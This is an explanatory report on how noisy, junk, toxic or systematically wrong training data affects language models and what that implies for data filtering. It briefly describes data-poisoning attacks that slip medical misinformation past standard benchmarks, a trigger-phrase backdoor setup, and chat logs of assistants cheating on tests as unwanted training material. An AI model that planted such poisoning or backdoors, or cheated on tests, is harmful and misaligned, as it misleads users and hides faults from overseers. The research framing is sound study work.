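# How flawed training data can still yield good AI models, and what that means for filtering data as a safety measure

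## Kinds of flawed data and ways a model can be good

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting existing text. Most of that text comes from the public web, which holds encyclopedias and court rulings along with spam, garbled scans, insults, false medical advice and instructions for crime. Developers usually remove much of the harmful or low-quality material before training, which is called data filtering. They reason that a model reproduces the patterns in its training data, so worse data should produce a worse model.

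Some experiments don't fit this reasoning well. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. The raw text gave the best predictions once the models were large enough and trained for long enough. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) mixed clean text with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. The resulting model wrote more toxic text at first but was easier to correct. By contrast, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced only 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation, and their models became more likely to repeat medical errors. Differences in what was wrong with the data and in what the researchers measured explain much of the conflict between these results.

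### From web text to finished model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development as a series of stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. The next and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (usually a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model will continue any text it receives, including insults. Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training. They fine-tune it on example answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

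The usual yardstick for pretraining is the loss. Before each token the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A lower loss is better, and perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. With the vocabulary that Mohri and colleagues used, guessing uniformly at random gives a loss of about 10.8. Their best model on a small sample of raw web text reached 3.37, the same loss as guessing uniformly among about 29 tokens. The loss doesn't measure truth or decency, so a model lowers its loss on a page of lies by getting better at predicting lies. This is why developers care so much about which pages go into the training data.

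### Why developers filter, and how

The most common reason to filter training data is cost, since a developer who can afford to train on only part of the web wants the most useful part. Bengio and colleagues list other reasons: reducing harmful content, removing duplicates and dangerous knowledge, and limiting copyright and privacy violations. Some filtering is routine even for the most capable models. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Fable 5 that it used deduplication and classification, among other cleaning methods, throughout training.

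The simplest filters are rules. One widely used rule keeps a page only if it contains at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with". In Mohri and colleagues' sample, that rule alone kept 50.4% of the text, a filter for English kept 28.2%, and a full pipeline that added deduplication and a quality classifier to the rules kept 2.1%.

A quality classifier is a small model that learns to tell a trusted collection of documents from ordinary web text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The developer converts each document into a list of numbers, trains the classifier on samples from both collections, scores every web page by how likely it is to belong to the trusted one, and keeps the top fraction. Toxicity filters instead remove pages that score too high for insults, threats or obscenity.

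"Quality" in this literature therefore means a score, and one score does not capture everything that can be wrong with a page. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that quality and toxicity were not well aligned. Books, for example, ranked among the highest-quality sources in their data but were also unusually profane and sexually explicit.

### Five kinds of flaw

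A more useful sorting starts from what a model could learn from the flawed text.

Random noise consists of errors that do not depend on the content and favour no particular wrong answer. For example, a worn scanner might misread a 5 sometimes as a 3 and sometimes as an 8 or a 6.

Junk text has little or no useful content. Menus and cookie notices are everyday examples. Mohri and colleagues made some by stringing together invented words ("htb hqovl bwdws") and some by shuffling the words of real web pages. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses "random noise" for garbled strings like those that decoding errors leave on the web. Here those strings count as junk rather than wrong answers because they make no claims.

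Systematic errors repeatedly point to the same wrong answer. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces one such error, the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy", to scanning software that read across two columns of a 1950s journal and joined "vegetative" to "electron". Decades later the term turned up in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Because the term was repeated, models could learn it. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently completed passages from the old papers with the phrase, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

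Some training data is accurate but unwanted because of what a model may do with it. An insult on a forum is a faithful sample of how some people write, but a model trained on it may write insults itself. A working recipe for a poison is correct chemistry, but the model may give it to someone. Writing insults is a matter of propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way, while giving out the recipe is a matter of knowledge.

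Demonstrations of bad conduct show an assistant behaving in ways the developer does not want its own assistant to behave. Examples include a chat log in which the assistant helps a user stalk someone and a programming exercise solved by cheating on the tests. Because such text resembles the situations in which people will use the finished model, it can teach the model a way of responding as well as a fact or a style.

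### Cases that strain the sorting

A quality classifier would probably keep a false medical claim written in textbook style, and a toxicity filter would find nothing to remove. Whether the claim counts as random noise or systematic error depends on the rest of the collection. A misprinted dose on one page is noise because other pages contradict it, but a false claim repeated on thousands of pages is a pattern the model can learn. The attack by Alber and colleagues introduced systematic error. According to Futurism, a technology news site, about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, or one million tokens in 100 billion, raised harmful content by 4.8%.

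Mohri and colleagues briefly checked how often the web pushes a model towards a wrong answer, using a language model to judge web pages that matched the keywords of exam questions. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. This is reassuring about textbook facts, but it is little evidence about subjects on which people campaign for a falsehood.

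Developers may also want to keep a page that contains harmful text, such as a history lesson that quotes a hateful post. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) sorts web pages into safe, topical (discussing a harm) and toxic (promoting it). It estimates that 2.1 to 4.1% of pages in the web collections it examined are toxic and 3.4 to 10.6% are topical. Filters often confuse the two, and one that does could remove more topical pages than toxic ones. Of the pages the paper's own classifier flagged as promoting hate or violence, 59% matched the reference labels, compared with 88% of the pages it flagged as toxic of any kind. Most of its false alarms resembled pages that only reported an incident.

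Philosophers of language call this the difference between using words and mentioning them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested classifiers on replies that mention hateful statements to rebut them. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, flagged 20% of the replies as toxic, and GPT-4 labelled about 9% of them hate speech. Cruder filters would do worse. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a keyword filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete their article explaining the mistake. The quoted post is best classed as wanted content that contains unwanted words. A model pretrained on it is still trained to predict those words, though with the condemnation around them.

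Junk can also become a systematic error when it appears in a consistent place. Anthropic built training documents in which gibberish follows one fixed trigger phrase. The gibberish has no content, but a model can learn from its position to produce nonsense after that phrase. A filter that judged only the gibberish would miss this pattern. Whether text counts as junk also depends on what the data is for. The English filter that kept 28.2% of the web sample removed a lot of good text in other languages.

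### Four meanings of "good"

A model can be good in several ways. It can have a low loss on clean text. It can give correct answers, which researchers measure with benchmarks. These are fixed sets of questions, such as the school science test ARC-Easy. It can behave safely as released, with no further intervention. It can also be easy to correct afterwards, meaning that more training, a written instruction, or steering (adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activations as it runs) removes a fault without much harm to the model's other abilities.

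People tend to assume that a low loss brings correct answers with it. Often it does, but Nait Saada and colleagues found a clear exception. As they filtered more strictly for resemblance to a trusted collection, accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose. The loss on the trusted collection itself usually fell at first and then climbed, in some cases above that of a model trained on unfiltered text. Their explanation lies in the classifier's score, which for an ideal classifier is

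$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of document $x$ in that collection. A page scores well by being likely in the trusted collection and also by being unlikely on the ordinary web. Strict filtering therefore favours the part of the trusted collection that least resembles the web. That part happens to lie close to the benchmark questions, and the model gets worse at predicting the rest.

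In a small experiment, Ru and colleagues trained one model on text with 5% uniformly random tokens and another on text with 5% random tokens clustered around a few values. The second model had lower loss on clean text, but simple classifiers built on its internal features averaged 69.8% accuracy on four tasks, compared with 71.1% for the first.

Filtering data can make a model more accurate but less safe, or safer but less accurate. When Longpre and colleagues removed low-quality pages, their models answered questions better in most subject areas but also produced more toxic text. Removing toxic pages reduced toxic output, but the strictest filter lowered question-answering scores by 2.7% on average and made the model worse at recognising toxicity. A model can also be unsafe without scoring any lower on benchmarks. In the medical experiment by Alber and colleagues, the corrupted models matched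 the clean ones on the standard medical tests.

The 4chan experiment shows that whether a dataset is the better choice can depend on how the model will be used. Li and colleagues compared a model trained on clean text alone with one whose training data was 10% 4chan. Their losses on ordinary web text were almost the same, at 2.60 and 2.62. After pretraining, the 4chan model was more toxic, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. With weak steering, it was less toxic, at 16.3 against 36.3. Developers should therefore prefer the clean data if they plan to release the base model unchanged, but they have a reason to consider the 4chan mix if they plan to steer it.

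### Adding flawed data or replacing clean data

Experiments also differ in whether they add flawed text to the clean text or replace some of the clean text with it. Suppose a fifth of the final mixture is flawed. If the researcher added the flawed text to a fixed amount of clean text, the total grew by a quarter, and a good result may be partly due to the extra training. If the researcher held the total fixed, the model lost a fifth of its clean text, and a bad result may come from that loss or from the flawed text.

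Li and colleagues added flawed data to a fixed amount of clean text, raising the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues also added junk to a fixed pool, up to eight times the pool's size, and trained the model long enough to go through the material repeatedly.

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of replacing other text with popular posts, rather than adding them to it. The study continued the training of existing models on posts from Twitter/X, raising the share of short, highly popular posts from 0 to 100% while keeping the number of tokens the same. The remaining posts were long ones that nobody had liked or shared. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, accuracy on a harder science test fell from 72.1 to 57.2, and the risk score for following harmful instructions on one safety test rose from 68.0 to 88.8. The model had scored 77.2 on the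 science test before this training, so even the unpopular posts did some damage. The further drop to 57.2 measures the effect of popular posts compared with unpopular ones, not the effect of adding popular posts to a full set of good text.

When the training budget is fixed, adding flawed data also reduces how much a model trains on clean data. Ru and colleagues added random tokens to a clean dataset but gave every model the same number of training steps, so the models with more random tokens spent fewer steps on real text. A 5% share of random tokens raised the loss by 0.2%, and the gap shrank when they compared models after equal training on clean text. The difference between adding flawed data and replacing clean data with it matters least when the flawed share is tiny. Alber and colleagues replaced clean tokens, but removing one clean token in 100,000 cannot plausibly explain what happened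 to their models.

The amount of clean text available determines which experiments are most relevant to a developer deciding whether to filter. If there is more than the training run can use, each bad page removed can be replaced with a better one, and the replacement experiments are the closer guide. If there is too little, filtering leaves a smaller dataset or one that repeats the same pages more often, and the question is whether training on the bad pages is better than leaving them out.

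## Random errors and why they average out

Models tolerate random noise better than any other flaw in training data, mainly because random errors are spread across many wrong answers, which can leave the right answer the most common. Suppose 10,000 people label the same photograph of a cat, choosing among ten labels, and half of them choose a wrong one at random. "Cat" still gets about 5,000 votes, while each of the nine wrong labels gets about 556. A neural network is rarely trained on the same photograph so many times, but it is trained on many similar photographs and can learn one rule for all of them.

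In general, let there be $K$ possible labels, and let a share $e$ of the training labels be wrong, with each wrong label equally likely. Then

$$P(\text{right label}) = 1-e, \qquad P(\text{each wrong label}) = \frac{e}{K-1}$$

The right label remains the most common one as long as the error rate $e$ is below $(K-1)/K$. With two classes this threshold is 50%, and with ten it is 90%. At the threshold every label is equally common, so the labels carry no information. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that some kinds of neural network can approach the best possible accuracy at any error rate below this threshold, given unlimited data.

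Systematic errors don't average out. If 60% of cat photographs are labeled "dog", the best guess for a cat is "dog", and more data of the same kind makes the model more confident in that answer. In a dataset of ten equally large classes, those errors would affect only 6% of the labels, but that is enough to make the model label cats as dogs. By comparison, 50% random noise leaves the best guess correct in every class.

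*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) compared random and systematic label errors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The systematic errors always replaced the right label with the next class on the list. With a third of the labels wrong, accuracy was 89.2% for random errors and 88.0% for systematic ones. With half wrong, it was 85.4% for random errors and 40.7% for systematic ones. Accuracy with systematic errors collapsed when the right label and the single wrong alternative were equally common, as the counting argument predicts.

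### What noise costs in data

The counting argument is older than modern neural networks. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past inspections, some of which reached the wrong verdict. Let $\eta$ be the share of wrong verdicts, and consider a rule that misjudges a share $d$ of travellers. It will disagree with the records at the rate

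$$\eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

The true rule has $d = 0$, so it disagrees least as long as $\eta$ is below one half. The official can therefore pick the rule with the fewest disagreements. But the gap between a good rule and a bad one shrinks as $\eta$ approaches one half, and the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. Raising the error rate from 20% to 40% cuts the gap to a third, so the official needs about nine times as many inspections.

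All of this assumes that the errors are independent. Angluin and Laird contrast their result with work on malicious errors, where an adversary picks the errors that do the most damage. For a wide range of problems, if 5% of the examples are malicious, no learning method can guarantee a rule that is wrong less than 5% of the time.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, showed that neural networks can learn from data in which most of the labels are wrong. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added images with random labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every correct one. Because some random labels happen to be right, about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with 10.1 if every label had been random. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85% with ten random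 labels for each correct one.

The networks needed more correct labels as the noise grew. To reach 90% on MNIST, they needed 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. The inverse-square rule predicts a 4.6-fold increase, close to the fivefold one observed. With $\alpha$ random labels per correct one, the gap is $1/(1+\alpha)$ of its clean size, so the total data required grows as $(1+\alpha)^2$ and the correct part of it as $1+\alpha$, which rises from 11 to 51.

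Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. For the same amount of data, however, clean labels always did better than labels with random noise.

### Averaging gradients

For each training example, the program that trains a neural network computes a gradient, which indicates how to change the network's weights to make the given label more probable. It averages the gradients over a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to match. Correctly labelled examples tend to push the weights in similar directions, while randomly labelled ones push in many directions, so their effects largely cancel out.

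Peng and Jin measured this in one layer of an untrained copy of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average similarity was 0.52 between gradients from correct tokens and 0.001 between gradients from random tokens. With half the tokens corrupted, doubling the batch from four sequences to eight raised the combined size of the correct gradients from 4.19 to 7.88, while the combined size of the random gradients rose only from 1.42 to 2.06. The correct gradients may agree less later in training, once the model has learned what all texts have in common.

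Larger batches therefore help. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made networks more robust to noise, and Peng and Jin could not get GPT-2 to train at high noise levels without them. Peng and Jin doubled the batch size when a third of the tokens were wrong and multiplied it by twelve when half were.

The errors do not cancel completely, even in an infinitely large batch. Rolnick and colleagues worked out that the remaining effect is a pull towards giving every class the same probability. This pull favours no particular wrong answer, so the model's top answer stays the same, but the model becomes less confident in it. When the researchers trained a small network with this pull built into the loss, instead of using wrong labels, its accuracy did not fall as the simulated noise increased.

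### When the network memorises the errors

Averaging works if the network has to fit one rule to many examples, but a large network can also learn each example separately. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained several standard networks on them. Most reached 100% accuracy on the training images and about 10% on new ones, which is no better than guessing. The random labels stayed the same throughout training, so the networks could memorise them over repeated passes. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily as the share of random labels increased.

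Memorisation can pass the noise on to new inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and objects but labelled 30% of the cats as objects. The best guess for any cat was still "animal", but a network trained until it made no errors on the training set labelled roughly 30% of new cats as objects. It treated other animals almost normally. The network behaved as if it drew each answer at random in the proportions found in the training data. Such errors can also vary from one network to the next. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks trained to memorise the same random labels differed substantially on images they had not seen.

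A network can memorise errors without losing the rule they contradict. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers in 5% of the examples. The model first learned to add, and after about 4,000 training steps it gave the correct sum even for problems whose training answer was wrong. It memorised the wrong answers later, while its accuracy on new problems stayed nearly perfect. For the memorised problems, the researchers could still read the first digit of the correct sum from a middle layer about half the time, before the last layer replaced it with the wrong digit.

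In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained a network with up to 80% wrong answers on a simpler task, addition that wraps around at 113 as a clock does at 12. The network did poorly on new problems. But when the researchers kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights, accuracy became nearly perfect, because the network had learned the rule and the memorised errors had been hiding it.

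The two studies differ on whether networks fit the correct or the wrong labels first. Liu and Lu found that when each training step used the whole dataset, their networks initially fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones. This weakens the case for stopping training early, a common remedy for noisy labels that relies on the network learning the rule before the errors.

### Comparing language models, classifiers and image generators

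In their main experiments, Peng and Jin trained three kinds of model on data with similar amounts of random noise. At the highest level, they added one wrong label for every correct one. They usually also doubled the training, so that each model saw as many correct labels as it would have without noise.

GPT-2's loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. The accuracy of an image classifier trained on ImageNet-1000, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, went from 73.8% to 74.8%. Peng and Jin also trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise from random pixels. They trained it on CIFAR-10 to produce an image of a requested class and checked the results with a separate classifier. The share of images that matched the request fell from 94.1% to 40.6%.

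Peng and Jin attribute the improvement on ImageNet to extra training, since the noisy model trained for 600 passes through the data and the clean one for 300. The improvement is therefore not evidence that wrong labels help. When they held the total amount of training fixed, the noisy model's accuracy fell to 71.1%, which is still a small loss for a dataset in which half the labels are wrong.

The paper's appendices also show that the GPT-2 experiment tested only errors in the prediction targets. A language model uses each token twice, once as a target to predict and again as context for later predictions. Peng and Jin replaced targets with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary but left the context clean, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-2 learns when the context is garbled too.

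### Top answers and samples

A simple calculation made for this report suggests that the language model and the diffusion model may have reacted to the noise in much the same way, although Peng and Jin describe the language model as remarkably resilient and the diffusion model's decline as catastrophic.

Consider a language model that learns the noisy data perfectly. Where clean text would give the next token $x$ a probability $p(x)$, half the training targets follow $p$ and the other half are uniform over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The model should then predict

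$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{V}$$

Since $q(x)$ is at least half of $p(x)$, the loss on clean text rises by at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The observed rise was 0.72, so nearly all of it could come from the model faithfully reproducing the noise, and very little from the model learning the language less well.

The loss on the noisy training data supports the same conclusion. A model that reproduced the noise exactly would have a training loss of about 7.54, and Peng and Jin measured 7.58. A model that ignored the noise would have a much higher loss, because it would give the random tokens almost no probability.

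An image generator that learns its data perfectly should also reproduce the noise. If half the images labelled "cat" show something else, half the images it generates for "cat" should too. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that a diffusion model trained on noisy labels learns a mixture of the true classes. The CIFAR-10 generator trained on clean labels matched the requested class 94.1% of the time, so one trained with half its labels wrong should match it about 47% of the time.

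The table compares these predictions with Peng and Jin's results at every noise level. The GPT-2 figures come from their runs with a fixed amount of training, where the rise at the highest noise level was 0.79. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes.

| Wrong labels per 100 correct | GPT-2 loss rise: predicted maximum | Observed | CIFAR-10 images matching request: predicted | Observed | CIFAR-100 images matching request: predicted | Observed |
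|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 85.5% | 84.2% | 59.3% | 54.3% |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 72.4% | 69.9% | 50.2% | 38.9% |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 62.7% | 57.9% | 43.5% | 30.4% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 47.0% | 40.6% | 32.6% | 17.0% |

The predictions are close for GPT-2 and account for most of the decline on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, they leave about a third of the decline unexplained, so noise must also have made it harder for that generator to learn what each class looks like.

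Much of the contrast between the types of model may therefore come from how researchers read out the answer. Random noise doesn't change which label a classifier finds most probable, and that label is its answer. A generator's output is instead sampled from its probabilities, so it contains noise in proportion to the noise in the training data. If the ImageNet classifier's answers were sampled from the probabilities it should have learned, at least half of them would be wrong. Similarly, about half the tokens sampled from the noisy GPT-2 without any adjustment would be random, even though its loss looks respectable. Taking the most probable token each time would avoid most of these errors.

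The noisy data still contain the information needed to generate the right class. Na and colleagues changed the training objective to account for how often images with a given label belong to each true class. In theory, the corrected model converges on the clean classes as long as the pattern of errors can be inverted mathematically. In experiments, its images matched the requested labels better than those of an ordinary diffusion model.

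### Context and the amount of correct data

Peng and Jin offer a different explanation, based on how rich the context is and how much correct information the training data contains. A classifier gets a whole image and produces one label, and a language model gets a long passage and produces one token. A diffusion model gets one label and has to produce a whole image, so an error in that label does more harm. If the total amount of correct information is large enough, it can outweigh the noise.

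The evidence for the second part is fairly good. With half the labels wrong, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 45.9% on a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, but it did not fall on the full dataset. This agrees with the earlier finding that noisier labels require more data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data, though, because the full dataset also has more classes, and a smaller dataset is easier to memorise.

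The argument from context is harder to assess, because the models that coped well were not judged by their samples. Peng and Jin ran a more direct test on two text tasks, replacing half the target texts with the output of a partly trained model, an imperfect teacher. The loss rose by 31.5% for translation, where the input is short, and by 17.9% for summarising news articles, where it is long. Faithful copying of the noise cannot explain these increases. Each target text was either entirely original or entirely replaced, so a perfect learner's loss would rise by at most 0.69 over a whole text, whereas the observed rises were 0.80 and 0.61 per token. Richer context may well have helped here, but the two tasks differ in many other ways, and both models had only half as many correct texts to learn from.

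### Errors in ordinary text

Unlike Peng and Jin's noise, a mistake on a web page is the same each time the model trains on that page. Peng and Jin drew new random tokens for every batch. Their clean GPT-2 run amounted to about 33 passes through the text, but the noisy model could not memorise a particular error because the errors changed on each pass.

Second, a model trained on ordinary text learns to predict a mistake and also uses it as context for predicting later tokens. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separated the two effects by corrupting about 10% of the tokens in the targets only, in the context only, or in both. They compared random replacements with plausible ones, which a language model had chosen to fit the preceding words. When the errors were in both the targets and the context, random and plausible replacements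 did similar damage. Random tokens did more harm as targets than as context in 99.6% of the test passages, while plausible tokens did more harm as context in 95.1%.

Peng and Jin's method therefore captures the more harmful role of random tokens but would miss the more harmful role of plausible ones, and human mistakes are often plausible. For example, a wrong date in a fluent sentence fits the words before it, and a model trained on the sentence also learns to use the wrong date to predict the words after it.

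## Junk text and the capacity to set it aside

Junk text is usually easy to recognise, whereas nothing on a fluent page shows that a date is wrong. Because junk documents come with their own context, a model with enough capacity can learn them separately. It can learn to predict more gibberish after "htb hqovl bwdws" without changing what it predicts after an English sentence. The random errors in Peng and Jin's experiments, by contrast, came right after clean text, so even a perfect learner had to give them some probability there.

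Ru and colleagues found that random tokens, the simplest kind of junk, do little damage. When they made up 20% of the training data for a model the size of GPT-2, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. Simple classifiers built on that model's features averaged 71.3% accuracy on four tasks, compared with 71.2% for a model trained on clean text alone. The paper's mathematical explanation assumes that clean and random passages never overlap, so that the preceding tokens always show which kind of text comes next. This assumption holds less well for the real web, where menus and product lists share most of their words with useful pages.

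### Raw web text against five filters

Mohri and colleagues tested real web junk by taking a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and making five filtered versions of it. Three of the filters were the common-word rule, the English filter and the full pipeline, known as DCLM-Baseline, which kept 2.1% of the text. The fourth, a rule against repeated lines and phrases, kept 45.3%. The fifth copied the recipe for RefinedWeb, a public dataset built with several such rules, and kept 13%.

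Their models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The researchers varied both model size and training length to find the lowest loss each dataset could produce with unlimited computing power. A model that reached the end of its dataset trained on it again. Each model's score was its average loss on three collections of filtered or AI-written text, so the raw sample had no advantage from resembling the test.

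After enough training, models with 330 million or more parameters did better on the raw sample than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models needed less training to reach that point. The 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of ever doing better on raw text than on the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes through the sample. Raw text gave the worst results of the six datasets with little compute and the best with the most compute. Question-answering benchmark scores followed roughly the same pattern, with more noise.

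One weakness of this design is that strict filtering left only about 14 million tokens in the DCLM-Baseline version, which a large model can soon memorise. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text. The raw sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training, though it was still almost seven times as large as the filtered one. The experiment shows that a developer who has run out of text can gain from the pages a filter would discard, but not that an average discarded page is as useful as an average kept one.

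### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues then added their two kinds of artificial junk to the same sample: strings of invented words, and shuffled web pages that the sample didn't already contain. Both kinds raised the loss of the smallest model, and the damage shrank as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, all but one of the mixtures with shuffled pages overtook the plain sample after about 11 billion tokens of training. The exception, which had eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, was still improving when training stopped at 100 billion tokens, and the researchers expect it would have overtaken the plain sample with more training.

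The random strings mostly just became less harmful, although a 20% addition helped slightly. Mohri and colleagues suggest that this addition may have discouraged memorisation, or that strings of short words separated by spaces may resemble real text enough to be useful.

Shuffled pages still contain information. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" destroys the grammar, but "France" and "Paris" still appear close together. Shuffled pages also helped because the alternative was repetition. After 11 billion tokens, a model trained on the plain sample had gone through the same pages about 16 times, and new pages in scrambled order were more useful than another pass through the old ones.

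Nait Saada and colleagues replaced some ordinary documents with shuffled ones. On a given test mixture, models trained with fewer shuffled documents usually had lower loss than models trained on the test mixture itself. The exception was models trained with no shuffled documents. A perfect learner would always do best when trained on the same kind of data as the test, so the cleaner text must have been easier to learn from. The advantage shrank as training data grew, which agrees with the finding that models trained on raw text need long training to catch up.

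### A model of capacity

Mohri and colleagues explain the effect of model size with a simplified mathematical model. Suppose the training data contains $k$ kinds of text. Each kind $i$ has its own rule for turning an input vector $x$ into an output vector $y$:

$$y = u_i v_i^{\top} x + \text{noise}$$

Inputs from different kinds of text are at right angles to one another, so it is possible to tell them apart perfectly. The learner is a single matrix of rank $r$, which means it can store at most $r$ independent patterns. Its lowest possible average squared error is then

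$$\sum_{j>r} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

where the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how much each pattern contributes to the outputs over the whole dataset. A pattern has a large singular value if its text is common or its effect on the output is strong. The best learner stores the largest patterns first, whether or not anyone wants them.

For example, suppose there is one kind of junk and two kinds of useful text, and their outputs are also at right angles, so that each singular value belongs to one kind of text. The junk has the value 3, and the useful kinds have the values 2 and 1. The table leaves out the unavoidable noise and gives the useful text the same weight with and without the junk.

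| Rank | Patterns stored with junk in the data | Error on useful text | Error on useful text after filtering out the junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Junk | 2² + 1² = 5 | 1 |
| 2 | Junk and the larger useful pattern | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | All three | 0 | 0 |

Filtering helps at ranks 1 and 2 because the junk takes up room that the useful patterns need. A learner of rank 3 has room for all three patterns, so filtering makes no difference. If the junk had the smallest value instead, a learner of rank 2 would store both useful patterns and not the junk, even without filtering.

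This matches the contrast between the 15-million-parameter model and the larger ones. But the mathematical model assumes unlimited data and leaves out the computing power spent on reading junk. It also can't explain why shuffled pages helped, because it treats a pattern learned from one kind of text as useless for another.

### Junk that a model cannot recognise

The assumption that a model can tell kinds of text apart fails at the start of a page. Mohri and colleagues examined a model trained on twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text. Its average loss over whole pages was lower than that of a model trained on the plain sample, but this advantage disappeared on the first token. With no earlier words to go on, a model can't tell whether a page is shuffled, so its prediction has to cover both cases. This matters little in practice, because most uses of a language model involve more than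 a few tokens.

Junk does much more harm when it looks like useful text throughout. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this harm by training models on invented biographies and calculating how many bits of information each model stored. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times, usually in varied wording, stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 1 bit for models that saw each fact 100 times.

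The researchers then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk, using biographies from an invented population of 100 million people. Most of these people never appeared, so the model had almost no chance to learn about any of them. It still saw each useful fact 100 times, which made training eight times as long. Even so, it stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as a model trained without junk.

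Longer training reduced the damage. The shortfall fell to a factor of 3 with 300 exposures to each useful fact, 1.5 with 600 and 1.3 with 1,000. The baseline in each case is still a clean model with only 100 exposures, which stores about half as much as a clean model would with 1,000.

Two variations help explain the loss. When the junk biographies repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the model stored as much useful knowledge as it did without junk. This fits the capacity argument, because facts about 1,000 people take up little room. In the other variation, a special token at the start of every useful biography cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and eliminated it with 300 exposures. The model had no information about what the token meant, but could learn that the facts after it were worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get a similar effect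 by putting the website's name, such as wikipedia.org, in front of each page.

Harder still are false statements in good prose, which Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn as facts if enough pages repeat them. To work out when a filter would help, they treat a model's answer as a vote among similar training examples. Let $p$ be the share of votes for the right answer, and suppose the filter keeps a fraction $a$ of the right examples and $b$ of the wrong ones. Filtering then lowers the loss by

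$$-\ln\left(p + (1-p)\,\frac{b}{a}\right)$$

A filter lowers the loss only if it keeps a larger fraction of the right examples than of the wrong ones. In a small check of medical genetics, about 92% of the pages that took a side supported the right answer, so a perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.08. If half the pages were wrong, it would lower the loss by 0.69. A filter that kept wrong medical genetics pages at twice the rate of right ones would raise the loss by 0.07.

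### What quality classifiers reward

A quality classifier could favour inaccurate pages if they were better written. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three classifiers they tested gave the rewritten versions higher scores on average. Depending on the classifier, roughly 5 to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted.

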